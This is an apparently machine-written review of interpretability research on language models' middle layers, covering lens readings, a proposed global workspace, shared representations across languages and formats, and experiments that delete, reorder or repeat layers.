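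In another example, the researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". At the fragment "ook", the readings went from "arithmetic" and "math" to "nine" and then "seven". In the last layers they switched to "edly", the fragment that came next. So the middle layers held something unrelated to the next token, as the stage hypothesis predicts. But the last layers replaced "seven" with the end of the word the model was copying, so the decoding stage must do more than convert whatever the middle layers have computed into a token.

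### Where the readings change

Gurnee and colleagues analysed 25 evenly spaced layers and numbered them from 0 to 100, as percentages of the model's depth. On this scale, they place the workspace between about 38 and 92, so only two of the 25 layers come after it.

Four statistics of the lens change near these depths. One is excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3), which is near zero when the scores across the vocabulary look like random noise.

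| Statistic | Before about 0.38 | Middle | Last few layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the top readings include the model's next token | Almost never | Slowly increasing | Jumps |
| Excess kurtosis of the token scores | Near zero | High | Falls |
| How often the same top reading recurs at nearby positions | About chance | Well above chance | Falls towards chance |
| Number of dimensions the lens directions occupy | Small | Most of those available | Rises a little further |

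The recurrence of readings across positions fits the hypothesis best. A representation of the input token or the next token should change from position to position, while a representation of the passage's topic should persist.

The researchers also used CKA to compare layers by their lens directions instead of their hidden states, with vocabulary tokens in place of texts. They found an early block covering about a third of the layers, a long middle block and a small late one.

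These five results are weaker evidence than five independent results would be, because they all depend on the same matrices. If J(l) describes the early layers badly, all five results will change at the depth where J(l) becomes accurate. Neighbouring layers also have similar matrices for much the same reason that they have similar hidden states. J(l) includes the effect of every layer that J(l+1) includes, plus one more.

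The lens is likely to do badly in early layers because the derivatives it averages can cancel. In the earlier example of two facts x and y, each 1 or −1, token B's lead is proportional to xy, so its derivative with respect to x is proportional to y, and vice versa. If each fact is 1 half the time and −1 the other half, both derivatives average zero. The lens would then show neither fact, although the prediction depends on both. The more layers remain, the more chances the model has to combine facts this way, so early readings could be empty even if the model's format never changed.

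Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the early layers may contain nothing the model could put into words yet, or may contain such content in a form that the averaged derivative misses. They also say that sampling only some of the layers makes the boundaries look sharper than they are. In a model with 100 layers, for example, a change spread over four layers would look like a single step. They add that some models change more gradually or have smaller blocks within the large ones.

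The late boundary has a different weakness. Like the logit lens, the Jacobian lens must converge on the model's output near the end, so some kind of "motor" region is certain to appear, and only its depth and abrupt start are informative. The researchers concede that they chose this boundary partly after seeing the results and have no principled definition that separates workspace from motor representations. The next token also sometimes appears in the middle layers.

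### Inputs halfway between two countries

The best evidence for the early boundary comes from an experiment that partly avoids the lens. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop global workspace theory, had pointed out that the original draft lacked evidence of "ignition", a sudden change in which the brain settles on one interpretation of a stimulus and makes it widely available. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) describe a possible test, which is to show a model an image at increasing contrast and check whether its representation switches on at a threshold. Gurnee and colleagues later added a test with blended words.

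They took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" and filled the gap with a mixture of two countries' embeddings:

e(α) = (1 − α) · e(B) + α · e(A)

At α = 0 the input is country B, and at α = 1 it is country A. They ran 16 pairs of countries through 40 sentences. At every layer, they measured how far the hidden state had moved along the line from the state for B to the state for A:

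share(α) = (h(α) − h(0)) · (h(1) − h(0)) / ‖h(1) − h(0)‖²

Here h(α) is the hidden state at the blended position after the given layer. The share is 0 for pure B and 1 for pure A, and the calculation doesn't use the Jacobian lens.

In the early layers, the share rose roughly in proportion to α. From about layer 38 onward, it stayed near 0 or 1 and switched between them at a threshold. So the way the model processes its input does change near the depth the lens picked out. Gurnee and colleagues mention related research by Janiak and colleagues, who found that middle-layer hidden states barely change over some ranges of blended inputs and change sharply between them.

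But the switch appears gradually across the layers. The researchers also measured the transition width, which is how much α must change to take the share from 10% to 90%. If the share were exactly proportional to α, the width would be 0.8. The measured width fell steeply between about layers 21 and 42, with layer 38 near the end of the decline. That range is more than half the length of the sensory region, so the change is not narrow by the definition of a phase boundary used here.

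Even so, gradual sharpening by identical layers can't easily explain the slope. If every layer reduced the width by the same factor, the width would shrink fastest at the start, when it is largest. Instead, the steepest part begins about a fifth of the way through the stack, which suggests that the processing changes there.

Different parts of the hidden state settle on one country at different depths, so a boundary could also lie at a different depth for each part. For each pair of countries, Gurnee and colleagues chose the most ambiguous blend and examined the individual sentences. In early layers, the share was near one half in most sentences. At about half depth, the part of the hidden state along the strongest lens directions had mostly settled on one country or the other, but the rest was still often in between. Both parts had settled by the middle of the workspace, at a relative depth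 of about 0.65.

Dehaene and Naccache accept that the model quickly settles on one interpretation, though they doubt whether its limits resemble those of a human workspace. The experiment shows that the hidden state gradually stops tracking small differences in the input. Under the stage hypothesis, an encoding stage should have this effect. But all the inputs were blends of country names in ordinary sentences, so the result doesn't show that the model represents France the same way in English, Chinese and Base64.

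It also comes from a model whose weights are not public. In the same set of commentaries, Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability research at Google DeepMind, reports an independent replication of some of the findings on an open-weight model. Hugging Face's *J-Space* also reproduces a small example on an open model. A small example can show that the readings make sense in another model, but not where the boundaries between its stages lie. Finding those boundaries would require repeating the layer-by-layer statistics, preferably at every layer, which the published code makes possible.

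### What the middle layers use the lens directions for

To test whether the model uses what the lens shows, Gurnee and colleagues edited the model's hidden state. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens readings from the middle layers included "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the hidden state's components along the "spider" and "ant" directions, the answer changed from 8 to 6.

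They repeated this on 50 questions that require an unstated intermediate step. Swapping that step changed the answer to the one implied by the new step in 70% of cases for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the intermediate step worked best about 17 percentage points earlier in the stack than swapping the answer, so the model seems to identify the animal first and use it to find the number of legs later. This is evidence against the alternative that the "ant" direction already contains some of the "6" direction, which would make a second step unnecessary.

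To test the lens directions together, the researchers removed the ten strongest ones at each position across a range of layers. They kept directions for tokens the model was already likely to output, so that they wouldn't just delete its answer. When the range was widest, Sonnet 4.5 went from answering almost all of the two-step questions correctly to almost none. Its predictions on ordinary text changed much less at most positions.

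The same pattern appeared across fourteen tasks. Even the widest removal had almost no effect on multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification or finding an answer in a passage. Performance on analogies, summaries, translation and decoding a simple cipher fell well below that of an unaltered Haiku 4.5. On grade-school maths problems, the removal did less damage when the model wrote out its steps than when it had to answer directly. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that writing the steps down reduces the need to hold them in the hidden state.

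They interpret the lens directions as a medium for flexible reasoning, as opposed to automatic processing. However, most of the damaged tasks also require the model to produce words that aren't in the prompt, while the unaffected ones mostly ask it to choose from a list, apply a label or copy words from the prompt. Anthropic's summary of the research lists "recalling simple facts" among the things that mostly don't involve these directions, yet performance on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge with free-form answers, dropped sharply. Removing directions tied to words may make it harder for the model to find words, in addition to disrupting reasoning. The spider example is better evidence for reasoning, because changing one intermediate step produces a specific new answer.

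The workspace does different jobs in different middle layers. In one experiment, a sentence about croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower implied France without naming it. The researchers asked the model to name either the country or a different one. Removing the "France" direction at relative depths of 0.75 to 0.92 made the model less likely to say France in both cases. Removing the same direction at depths of 0.38 to 0.54 did not impair the model's ability to name France, but made it about five times as likely to say France when asked for a different country.

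For "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7", the lens readings in Opus 4.5 showed 21 first, then 42, and finally 49. Gurnee and colleagues changed each value at one layer at a time, without using lens directions. Changing 21 altered the answer only around a relative depth of 0.71, changing 42 only around 0.79, and changing 49 only in the last few layers. The last addition therefore finishes close to the output, where, under the hypothesis, there should be little more than decoding.

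### How widely the model shares this format

A model could reason with lens directions even if each task used its own. To test whether tasks share them, the researchers took prompts about different facts related to one concept, such as the capital, language and continent of France. They then swapped the "France" and "China" directions in the same way for every prompt. If different parts of the model use the same representation, each answer should change to the correct one for China.

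Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, this happened in 76 of 192 trials. Exchanges succeeded in 42 of 48 attempts with countries, but in none of the 48 with numbers. Doubling the strength of the exchange raised the total number of successes to 101. Exchanges tended to fail when the original concept was weak in the lens. The model may represent small numbers in directions that don't match individual number tokens, or it may compute with them in some other way. These results are good evidence of a shared format for countries, but much weaker evidence that every task in the middle layers uses one.

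The model's weights also suggest that lens directions are unusually easy for other components to read. In the workspace, the next MLP responds up to about ten times as strongly to a lens direction as to a random direction of the same size, whereas before the workspace it responds about equally to both. A small group of attention heads, most of them in the first half of the workspace, copies lens directions to other positions. Disabling this group changed the lens readings much more than disabling random heads did. This complicates the claim by Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues that mixing between positions mostly stops in the middle layers, because a few heads can move important information even when most do very little. The comparison assumes that Claude behaves like the models they studied.

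Lens directions make up a small part of the hidden state. At a typical position in the workspace, about 25 are active above chance. Together, they explain at most 10% of the variance in the hidden states beyond what the same number of random directions would explain. Dehaene and Naccache point out that 25 directions may represent far fewer separate ideas, since several directions can describe facets of the same idea.

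A component that explains little of the variance can still have a large effect on the model's answer, because variance measures only size. For 90 two-step questions, Gurnee and colleagues built representations of the intermediate concept without using the lens and split each into two parts. The part made of lens directions explained only 10% to 15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61% of cases. Swapping the remainder did so in 28% of cases, and in only 6% when they also prevented the swap from changing the relevant lens directions in later layers.

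But some of the processing in the middle doesn't rely on these directions. When the researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage and swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French", it named French as the passage's language and Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in it. Yet it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. In another test, the model had to break lines at a consistent width, which requires keeping track of their length. No numbers appeared in the lens while it did this, but they did appear when the researchers asked for the length. Changing them altered the answer but never where the model broke a line.

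The model therefore keeps at least two usable versions of the same information, and only one is in the format the lens detects. Butlin, Shiller and colleagues, who study possible consciousness in AI systems, question whether "broadcast" is the right word for how the model shares information. In the traditional theory, a workspace sends information to a set of distinct modules. A language model may instead consist of many circuits of varying complexity, many of which may never receive what is in the workspace. On that view, the middle layers would contain both a shared format and much specialised processing.

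Some of that processing still depends on the surface form of the text. To see what else the hidden states represent, Gurnee and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to describe each hidden state with a few directions from a large set. Most of these directions had little connection to particular lens directions and tended to track syntax and other low-level details. For example, one responded to the first digit of a page range in a citation, and another to section headings in Markdown. A shared format for concepts can therefore emerge in the middle layers while much of the hidden state still represents how the text is written.

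## Do different languages and formats share the middle layers?

Swapping "France" and "China" in Claude tested whether different questions share a format, but not whether different languages and notations do. Translation prompts can test that. They can also distinguish late decoding from late computation, which the earlier lens results did not.

### A detour through English

Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) ran such a test in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, using the three sizes of Llama-2, whose training text was 89.7% English and 0.13% Chinese. A typical prompt listed four French words with their Chinese translations, then "fleur" and an opening quotation mark, so the correct next token was 花 ("flower"). Other prompts asked the model to repeat a Chinese word or to fill a gap in a Chinese sentence. The 139 Chinese words were all single tokens with single-token English translations,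 so the logit lens at the last position could give a probability for both the Chinese word and the English word at every layer.

When the model translated or filled gaps, neither the English word nor the Chinese word had noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. The English word's probability rose sharply around the middle, then fell as the Chinese word's probability grew. The Chinese word's probability rose sharply in about the last five layers.

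Wendler and colleagues also measured how much of the hidden state h points in directions that affect the lens at all. With w for a token's row in the unembedding, their "token energy" E is given by

E(h)² = average of cos²(h, w) over all tokens / average of cos²(w, w′) over all pairs of tokens

For translation into Chinese in the 80-layer model, the measurements divide the stack into three phases:

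| Layers | Entropy of the reading | Token energy | More probable word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 40 | About 14 bits, out of a possible 15 | About 20% | Neither |
| 41 to 70 | 1 to 2 bits | About 20% | English |
| 71 to 80 | Low | Rises to 30% | Chinese |

Wendler and colleagues call these phases input space, concept space and output space. In input space, the model joins word fragments and builds up features, and the hidden state is nearly perpendicular to the output tokens. In concept space, the hidden state represents a concept and lies closer to the tokens that can express it. English tokens lie closest because the model saw so much English in training. In output space, the model turns the concept into a word of the target language and drops information that isn't needed to predict the next token. On this account, Llama-2 translates "fleur" into Chinese through a concept that lies nearer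 to English words, rather than through the English word itself.

For these simple tasks, the results suggest that the late layers are decoding the answer rather than still computing it. The 80-layer model has the right concept about 30 layers before the Chinese word becomes the more probable one.

Even when the model only had to repeat a word, the English equivalent usually became probable before the word itself. The exception was Chinese, where the two rose together. Wendler and colleagues suspect that the tokeniser explains this, because all their Chinese words had a token of their own, compared with 55% of the French words, 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian. The model may therefore go through English partly because many words in the other languages have no single token.

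### Moving a concept from one prompt to another

A lens reading can't show that the model uses the concept. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, tested this by copying hidden states between runs, a technique known as activation patching. One prompt asked Llama 2 7B to translate "book" from German to Italian, and the other to translate "lemon" from French to Chinese. At one layer at a time, they copied the hidden state at the last position of the first prompt into the second:

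| Layer of the copied state (out of 32) | The model's answer to the second prompt |
|---|---|
| 0 to 11 | "Lemon" in Chinese |
| 12 to about 16 | "Lemon" in Italian |
| About 16 onward | "Book" in Italian |

So at the last position, the model settles the output language from about layer 12 and the concept only from about layer 16. If it had stored "book in Italian" as a single item, both would have changed at the same layer.

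The result also changes how to interpret the first phase that Wendler and colleagues found. Their prompts end with a quotation mark, whose hidden state contains nothing about the word to translate until about halfway through the layers. As with GPT-2's prediction of "plasma", the lens could not show "flower" until attention had copied the information to that position. The first phase is therefore not evidence that encoding takes half the layers.

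Dumas and colleagues next replaced the hidden states at the word itself, in a chosen layer and all later ones. The model then answered with the Chinese word for "book", which was not the correct answer to either prompt. This worked when the replacement started at layer 15 or earlier. When it started later, the last position had already received the original word.

But the model might still represent "book" separately in each language and have a separate translation circuit for each pair. Suppose instead that the hidden state for a word is the sum of a concept part and a language part. Averaging it over k languages gives

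average state = concept part + (1/k) · sum of the k language parts

Averaging a concept's states across languages leaves the concept intact. When Dumas and colleagues averaged the states for German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian words, the probability of the right Chinese answer went up. If each language had its own version of the concept, the average would be a blend that no translation circuit was trained to process. They saw the same improvement in five other models, including Aya 23 8B, which its developers trained specifically to be multilingual. Averaging over different prompts with the same pair of languages did not help, so the gain came from mixing languages.

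The average included the Chinese word, which was also the correct answer, so part of the gain could come from copying. In another experiment, which avoids this problem, Dumas and colleagues inserted averaged states into a prompt that asked for a definition in English or French. The average included no words from the language of the definition. The model's definitions were about as good as those it gave when prompted with the word directly, and sometimes better.

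These experiments are strong evidence that the model can read a component common to several languages, but they cover only simple concepts, mostly nouns. Dumas and colleagues did not test words with no close equivalent in other languages, such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods. The order of language and concept can also vary. Dumas and colleagues cite research by Fierro and colleagues, who found the opposite order when models recalled facts.

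### The opposite of "small"

Languages could share representations of nouns without sharing any computation on them. In 2025, interpretability researchers tested for shared computation by examining how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a sentence asking for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They described the model's activity using features, which are learned components that each respond to something recognisable, and traced which features activate which others.

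The circuits were similar in all three languages. Features for "small" and for antonyms fed into features for largeness, and most of these features were active in many languages. Separate features represented the language of the prompt and, near the output, helped select "large" or its French or Chinese equivalent.

The researchers then edited each set of features separately. When they replaced the antonym features with synonym features taken from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym of "small" in whichever language the prompt used. Replacing the features for "small" with those for "hot" produced an opposite of "hot", also in the prompt's language. Replacing the language features changed the language of the answer but not its meaning. The synonym features from English therefore also work in French and Chinese, which is better evidence for shared computation than similar hidden states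 would be.

The edits required unnaturally strong activations, about six times the normal level in the synonym experiment. The circuits also overlapped only partly. Of 27 features the researchers classed as multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 were influential enough to appear in all three simplified circuits.

A wider comparison used paragraphs on many topics and their French and Chinese translations. For each layer, the researchers divided the number of features active in both versions by the number active in either. Relative to unrelated paragraphs, this overlap was low near the input and output and higher in the middle. It was also higher in Haiku than in a smaller model, especially between languages with different scripts. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) found a similar arrangement, in which all languages share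 a representation inside the model and later layers do language-specific decoding. Changing a small set of features was enough to change the output language.

### Sums, code, images and sounds

In *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested whether other kinds of input also share the format. They proposed that this shared space is partly readable in the model's dominant language.

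One study compared 5,260 English sentences with their Chinese translations. At each layer, it measured the cosine similarity between the two hidden states and subtracted the average for sentences that don't match. The hidden states of translations were more similar than those of mismatched sentences, most clearly in the middle layers. This held for two Llama models, for Baichuan-2, which was trained mostly on Chinese, and for BLOOM, which has no dominant language.

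For arithmetic, they compared expressions such as "5+3" with expressions in words. "5+3" was close to "five plus three", which could reflect similar embeddings. It was also closer to "two plus six" than to expressions with a different value, but this may come from the size of the inputs rather than from a sum in the hidden state. The second number was always a single digit, so two expressions with the same value must have first numbers within 8 of each other, while expressions with different values can have first numbers much further apart.

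The code experiments have a similar problem. In a Python list such as "[1.0, 2.0,", the middle layers of Llama-2 favoured "and" over the actual next token. Wu and colleagues take this to show that the model processes code through ordinary English. However, "and" is also a plausible next word in a prose list. The middle layers may be predicting the next word as if in general text, and later layers may then apply Python's rules, much as Gupta and colleagues describe for common words.

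Images and sounds gave weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Pictures were closer to their own captions, and sound clips to their own labels, than to mismatched ones. In the middle layers of the vision-language model LLaVA, the nearest token to a patch of plain colour was the English name of that colour up to a little over 20% of the time, far more than chance with a vocabulary of thousands of tokens.

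Wu and colleagues tested whether models use the shared space by steering them with English words. For prompts such as "4=1+", they added the difference between the states for "two" and "three". At the best steering strength, the models wrote "2+1" instead of "3" in more than 90% of cases. Wu and colleagues conclude that the edit affected the models' reasoning, because the models added 1 to make up for the smaller number. But they made the edit at layer 25 of 32 in Llama-3 and layer 30 of 32 in Llama-2, which is late enough that it could have just replaced the output token. The model would then receive "4=1+2" on its next pass and add "+1" to balance the equation.

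An edit made while Llama-2 was producing Python code is more convincing because it was made at layer 17, which is past the midpoint. Python's "range" function accepts either an end point or both a start and an end. Adding the direction from the English word "end" to the word "start" made the model switch to the two-number version in up to 67% of 159 cases. The layers after the midpoint can therefore use an English word's direction while producing code, at least for a function whose arguments have English names.

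### Four sentences in Qwen

Wu and colleagues compared each translation with unrelated sentences in the other language. A harder test is whether a sentence is closer to its translation than to an unrelated sentence in its own language. In *LLM Neuroanatomy II*, Ng ran this test on Qwen3.5-27B with a factual sentence and a line of poetry, each in English and Chinese. He averaged the hidden states over each sentence and computed the cosine similarity of all six pairs at every layer.

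The middle column below gives Ng's averages over all layers. He also subtracted the mean of the four states at each layer, which forces the average cosine down to −1/3 regardless of the sentences. The right-hand column shows the cosines this subtraction would produce at a layer whose raw cosines equalled his averages, assuming hidden states of equal length.

| Pair | Raw cosine | After subtracting the mean |
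|---|---|---|
| Same content, different language | 0.920 | 0.12 |
| Same language, different content | 0.882 | −0.30 |
| Different language and content | 0.835 | −0.82 |

Ng inferred from the negative values that the model actively separates content from language. In the table, a difference of 0.04 between two high cosines is enough to give them opposite signs. That leaves the order of the raw averages, which are higher for shared content than for shared language. Between the two English sentences and the two poems, this order held from about layer 15 of 64.

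A shared format predicts this order, but the evidence is only two pairs of each kind. The fact is about photosynthesis and the poem is about the moon over the sea, although Ng describes all four sentences as being on the same subject. The fact and the poem differ in topic and genre as well as in what they assert, so the comparison tests only a very coarse difference in content. Two statements about photosynthesis, one of them false, would be a harder test.

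Ng built on an experiment by Evan Maunder, a reader of his earlier post, who ran one sentence through a model in English, Mandarin and Base64. The three versions became almost identical in the middle layers by raw cosine similarity. The experiment had no unrelated sentences for comparison, so this is weak evidence that different languages and formats share those layers. In Ng's own data, all six pairs reached a raw cosine similarity of nearly 1.0 by about layer 5, including pairs with nothing in common.

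### Teaching a model a new language at its ends

If the early and late layers convert between languages and a common format, a model should be able to learn a new language without changing its middle layers. Salim, Ku and Pao tried this with Javanese and Sundanese in *Positional Cognitive Specialization*. They trained Llama 2 7B on 52,000 machine-translated instructions while keeping some of its 32 layers fixed.

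Training the last 10 layers made the model good at translating words into Javanese, whereas training the first 10 gave no improvement. Training the first layers did improve translation from Javanese into languages the model already knew. For this direction, training more and more layers, starting from the last, barely helped until the first layers were included. Early layers therefore seem to matter most for understanding the new language and late layers for producing it.

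Training only the first four and last four layers, 25% of the total, gave results within 2% to 3% of training the whole model. When Salim and colleagues instead trained eight layers closer to the middle, performance fell, most clearly on word translation. The existing middle layers could evidently process Javanese once the outer layers had learned to convert it.

However, the 25% does not include the embedding and unembedding, which Salim and colleagues also trained. In the one-sided experiments, they trained the embedding only with the front layers and the unembedding only with the rear ones, so part of the division between understanding and production could come from these two matrices. Full training is also a modest standard here, because the dataset was small and machine-translated. With a larger dataset, the middle layers might learn something about Javanese that they couldn't learn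 from this one.

The location of language-specific neurons is also consistent with shared middle layers. Salim and colleagues cite Tang and colleagues, who identified these neurons by their activity on text in each language and found them concentrated in the first and last layers. They also cite Zhao and colleagues, who found that the early and late layers process mostly non-English tokens and the middle layers mostly English ones. Near the input, a "Chinese" neuron may respond to particular characters and have little to do with the language itself. The neuron counts therefore support the claims about the first and last layers more than the claim that the middle layers share a common format.

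### Is the shared format English?

Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) argue in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* that the middle layers work in a space centred on English, rather than in one that favours no language or in the language of the input.

They had four models write sentences in other languages and checked whether the English equivalent of each word appeared in the logit lens readings. In Mandarin, it appeared for 71% of words in Gemma-2-27B, 69% in Mixtral-8x22B, 55% in Llama 3.1 70B and 41% in Aya-23-35B. Gemma had the least multilingual training of the four and Aya the most. English equivalents often appeared for nouns and verbs, but in Llama and Aya they seldom appeared for words such as articles and prepositions. So even by this measure, the models don't compose a whole English sentence and then translate it.

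Schut and colleagues also steered the models towards topics by adding vectors computed from example sentences. Vectors from English sentences worked better than vectors from sentences in the language the model was writing in. They argue that every language should have worked equally well in a language-neutral space. But a model that has seen far more English may form more precise representations of English examples, which would produce better vectors even in a neutral space. Wu and colleagues found English about as effective as Spanish or Chinese when they steered the sentiment of Llama-3's output, so the advantage may also depend on the task.

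Another experiment by Schut and colleagues fits a neutral space at least as well. They blended the hidden states for the same fact in two languages, such as the capital of Canada in English and Dutch. Accuracy stayed between the levels for the two languages, while the language of the answer changed. One would expect this if the hidden state is a sum of content and language, as in the averaging experiment by Dumas and colleagues. However, the models tended to answer in English.

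*When Language Shapes Thought* (2025) defends the view that models work in the language of the input. GPT and Gemini models answered questions better in the original language than in English translation, for every language tested. But translation can lose information before the text reaches the model, and test scores don't show what format the middle layers use.

The logit lens is a poor way to settle this dispute because it can only return tokens from the vocabulary. In BLOOM, translations had similar middle-layer states, but the nearest tokens were mostly symbols with no clear meaning. Languages can therefore share a format that doesn't resemble any language under the lens. In Baichuan-2, the middle-layer readings leaned towards Chinese even when the input was English. The favoured language follows the training data, so it is not always English.

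The lens can also show a strong preference for English when the hidden state is almost equally close to the English and Chinese words. In the 80-layer Llama-2, the normalised hidden state has a length of about 90 and a typical unembedding row has a length of about 1.5. A token's score is the product of these lengths and the cosine between the two vectors. If the cosine for "flower" is only 0.02 higher than that for 花, its score is 2.7 higher, which makes it about 15 times as probable.

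A tuned lens can't correct for this. Wendler and colleagues point out that training it to match a Chinese output would remove the English readings they wanted to study. Better controls are possible with the ordinary lens. *LinguaMap* (2026) reassembles whole words before assigning them a language, because many languages share word fragments. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (2026) includes prompts that translate between two non-English languages, and still counts English as a language the readings could match.

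Other recent results suggest that models may use intermediate languages other than English. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) applied the logit lens to three models. CAT-Thinking, a model trained on Japanese, showed mostly Japanese tokens from the early layers onward, while Qwen-3 and Swallow showed many Chinese tokens. The paper treats these readings as only suggestive.

The circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku suggest that both sides could be partly right, with languages sharing the computation while English remains the default output. The model's features for largeness responded in many languages, but they had stronger direct connections to "large" and "big" in English. Other languages relied more on additional features that select the right word.

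*Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) concludes that when a prompt begins in English and requires an answer in another language, the model first adopts English, or another common language in Latin script, and switches to the requested language later. When the answer was due in Norwegian Nynorsk, the probability of English function words rose from 0.012 at layer 16 to 0.47 at layer 22, then fell to 0.03 by layer 33. When it was due in Russian, the probability of Cyrillic tokens stayed at or below 0.10 through layer 23, jumped to 0.38 at layer 24 and reached 0.97 by layer 33. Activation patching placed the changes at about the same layers.

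Some of the default may come from the prompts, since they start in English. Schut and colleagues also seldom found English function words in the middle layers of Llama and Aya. But if the default is general, many of the English words that lenses show in the middle layers are what the model would write if nothing later changed the language. Those words would then be poor evidence about the language the model computes in.

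## What happens when layers are removed, reordered or repeated?

The experiments with swapped concepts and averaged languages changed what the middle layers receive. Other experiments change the layers themselves, by deleting one, swapping two or running a block of them twice. If all the middle layers read and write the same format, each should still work on a hidden state from a different middle layer. A layer that converts one format into another should fail if its input is in the wrong format.

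### One layer at a time

Lad and colleagues tested the effect of deleting each layer and swapping neighbouring layers in four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, using one million tokens from the Pile. They deleted a layer by setting its output to zero, which left the hidden state unchanged, and swapped two layers by running the later one first. Without retraining, the altered models kept 72% to 95% of their original top predictions.

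Most of the damage came from changing layers at either end of the stack. Deleting or swapping the first layer ruined every model's predictions, spreading probability over many tokens instead of concentrating it on one wrong token. Swapping the last two layers did similar damage in some models, but the GPT-2 models kept most of their predictions.

In the middle, swapping two layers did less harm than deleting one. Lad and colleagues take this as a sign that some of the layers' operations give the same result in either order. But small updates would have this effect whatever the layers do. With f₁ and f₂ for what two neighbouring layers add to the hidden state h, the two orders give

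normal: h + f₁(h) + f₂(h + f₁(h))

swapped: h + f₂(h) + f₁(h + f₂(h))

If two adjacent layers each change the hidden state h only slightly, each adds nearly the same vector whichever runs first. The result in either order is about h + f₁(h) + f₂(h), where f₁ and f₂ are the layers' updates, whereas deleting a layer removes one of those updates. For example, if each update is 5% as long as the hidden state, and a 5% change in a layer's input changes its update by about 5%, then deleting a layer shifts the hidden state by about 5%, while swapping the two shifts it by well under 1%.

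### Three explanations of robustness

The middle layers could tolerate removal, reordering and reuse because they share a format, but there are two other possible explanations. Each layer might do so little that neither its absence nor its position matters much. Or several layers might do the same work, so that the others make up for a missing one. Lad and colleagues favour this last explanation. They suggest that the residual stream lets several pathways contribute to the same prediction, and that later layers may repair some of the damage.

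So robustness alone can't establish a shared format. The explanations do differ in what they predict for other experiments:

| Experiment | Shared format, different work | Each layer does little | Several layers do the same work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete one middle layer | Harm to the tasks that need it | Little harm to any task | Little harm to any task |
| Delete more and more layers | Harm grows with each one | Harm grows slowly | Little harm until the last copy goes |
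| Replace middle layers with copies of one of them | Severe harm | Little harm from a few copies | Little harm |
| Run a block twice | Little harm, even where deleting the block is harmful | Little harm, as with deletion | Little harm, as with deletion |

More than one explanation could hold in the same model, and real layers needn't fit any column exactly.

### Shuffling and copying the middle layers

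In *Transformer Layers as Painters*, Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024) tested several ways of altering a long run of middle layers at once, mainly in Llama2-7B. They left the first and last few layers unchanged and again did no retraining. Their scores are medians over five benchmarks, scaled so that 0 is guessing and 1 is the intact model.

Replacing the middle layers with copies of the centre layer did the most harm, and performance soon fell to the level of guessing. Leaving the middle layers out did less harm. Running them side by side on the same input and averaging their outputs did less still, and running them in reverse order was less harmful than that. Running them in a random order, with results averaged over ten shuffles, was among the least harmful changes. Sun and colleagues suggest that a random order does less harm than a reversed one because it leaves some pairs of layers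 in their original sequence.

Running the layers in the wrong order therefore works better than skipping them, so the layers must do something useful. They can also do much of it on inputs they never received in training. This supports the idea that the layers share a format more than the idea that each layer does little.

The failure of the copies is good evidence that layers aren't interchangeable, but weaker evidence that each layer's update isn't small. Sixteen perpendicular updates of length 1 add up to a vector of length 4, because their squared lengths add, while sixteen identical updates add up to one of length 16. Copies of one layer could therefore push the hidden state far from its usual value even if a single copy hardly mattered. Consistent with this, Sun and colleagues found that the hidden states drifted apart from one another when they replaced layers with copies, but not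 when they skipped those layers.

Averaging has a similar side effect. If M layers run side by side, the average of their outputs is

h + (1/M) · (sum of the M updates)

so each layer contributes only 1/M of its usual update. Feeding the average back through the same layers three times improved the scores, and the best number of passes grew roughly in proportion to M. Sun and colleagues propose that some layers contribute only once others have prepared the input, as a painter of wheels might wait for the body of the car. The formula offers a simpler account, since about M passes would restore the updates to full size.

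Robustness to these changes also varies between models. Mistral-7B behaved much like Llama2-7B, but Pythia-6.9B was less robust, especially to reordering. A common training method and a residual stream therefore don't guarantee that the middle layers can run in any order.

### Removing up to half the layers

Engineers delete layers to make models cheaper, and their results show how far the robustness goes. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, pruned models with 32 to 80 layers. For every block of n layers, they measured the angle between the hidden state going in and the one coming out, at the last token of a text:

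distance = (1/π) · arccos(cosine of the two hidden states)

They removed the block with the smallest distance, then repaired most of the damage to the models with a small amount of further training, on 164 or 328 million tokens of web text.

On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, accuracy stayed nearly flat as more layers were removed, then dropped abruptly to the level of random guessing. The drop came after removing 45% to 55% of the layers in Llama-2 models, 35% in Mistral 7B, 25% in Phi-2 and about 20% in Qwen models. Fine-tuning the models after removing layers, called healing, shifted the point of the drop only slightly.

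Multiple-choice scoring can turn a gradual decline into a sudden collapse, so a collapse does not necessarily mean that several layers did the same work and the last of them was removed. If the right letter leads by 4 points and each deletion lowers the lead by 0.3, the answer stays right for 13 deletions and is wrong after the 14th. Consistent with this, the healed models' error in predicting ordinary text rose slowly and steadily through the same range.

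The layers that were easiest to remove were mostly deep ones rather than central ones. Gromov and colleagues got nearly the same results after healing when they simply removed the deepest layers except the last. Removing half the layers of an 80-layer model this way connects layer 39 directly to layer 80 and cuts out most of the region where Llama-2 went from English to Chinese words in the translation experiments. Choosing an answer letter on MMLU evidently requires little of that region, so the MMLU results are weak evidence about decoding in general.

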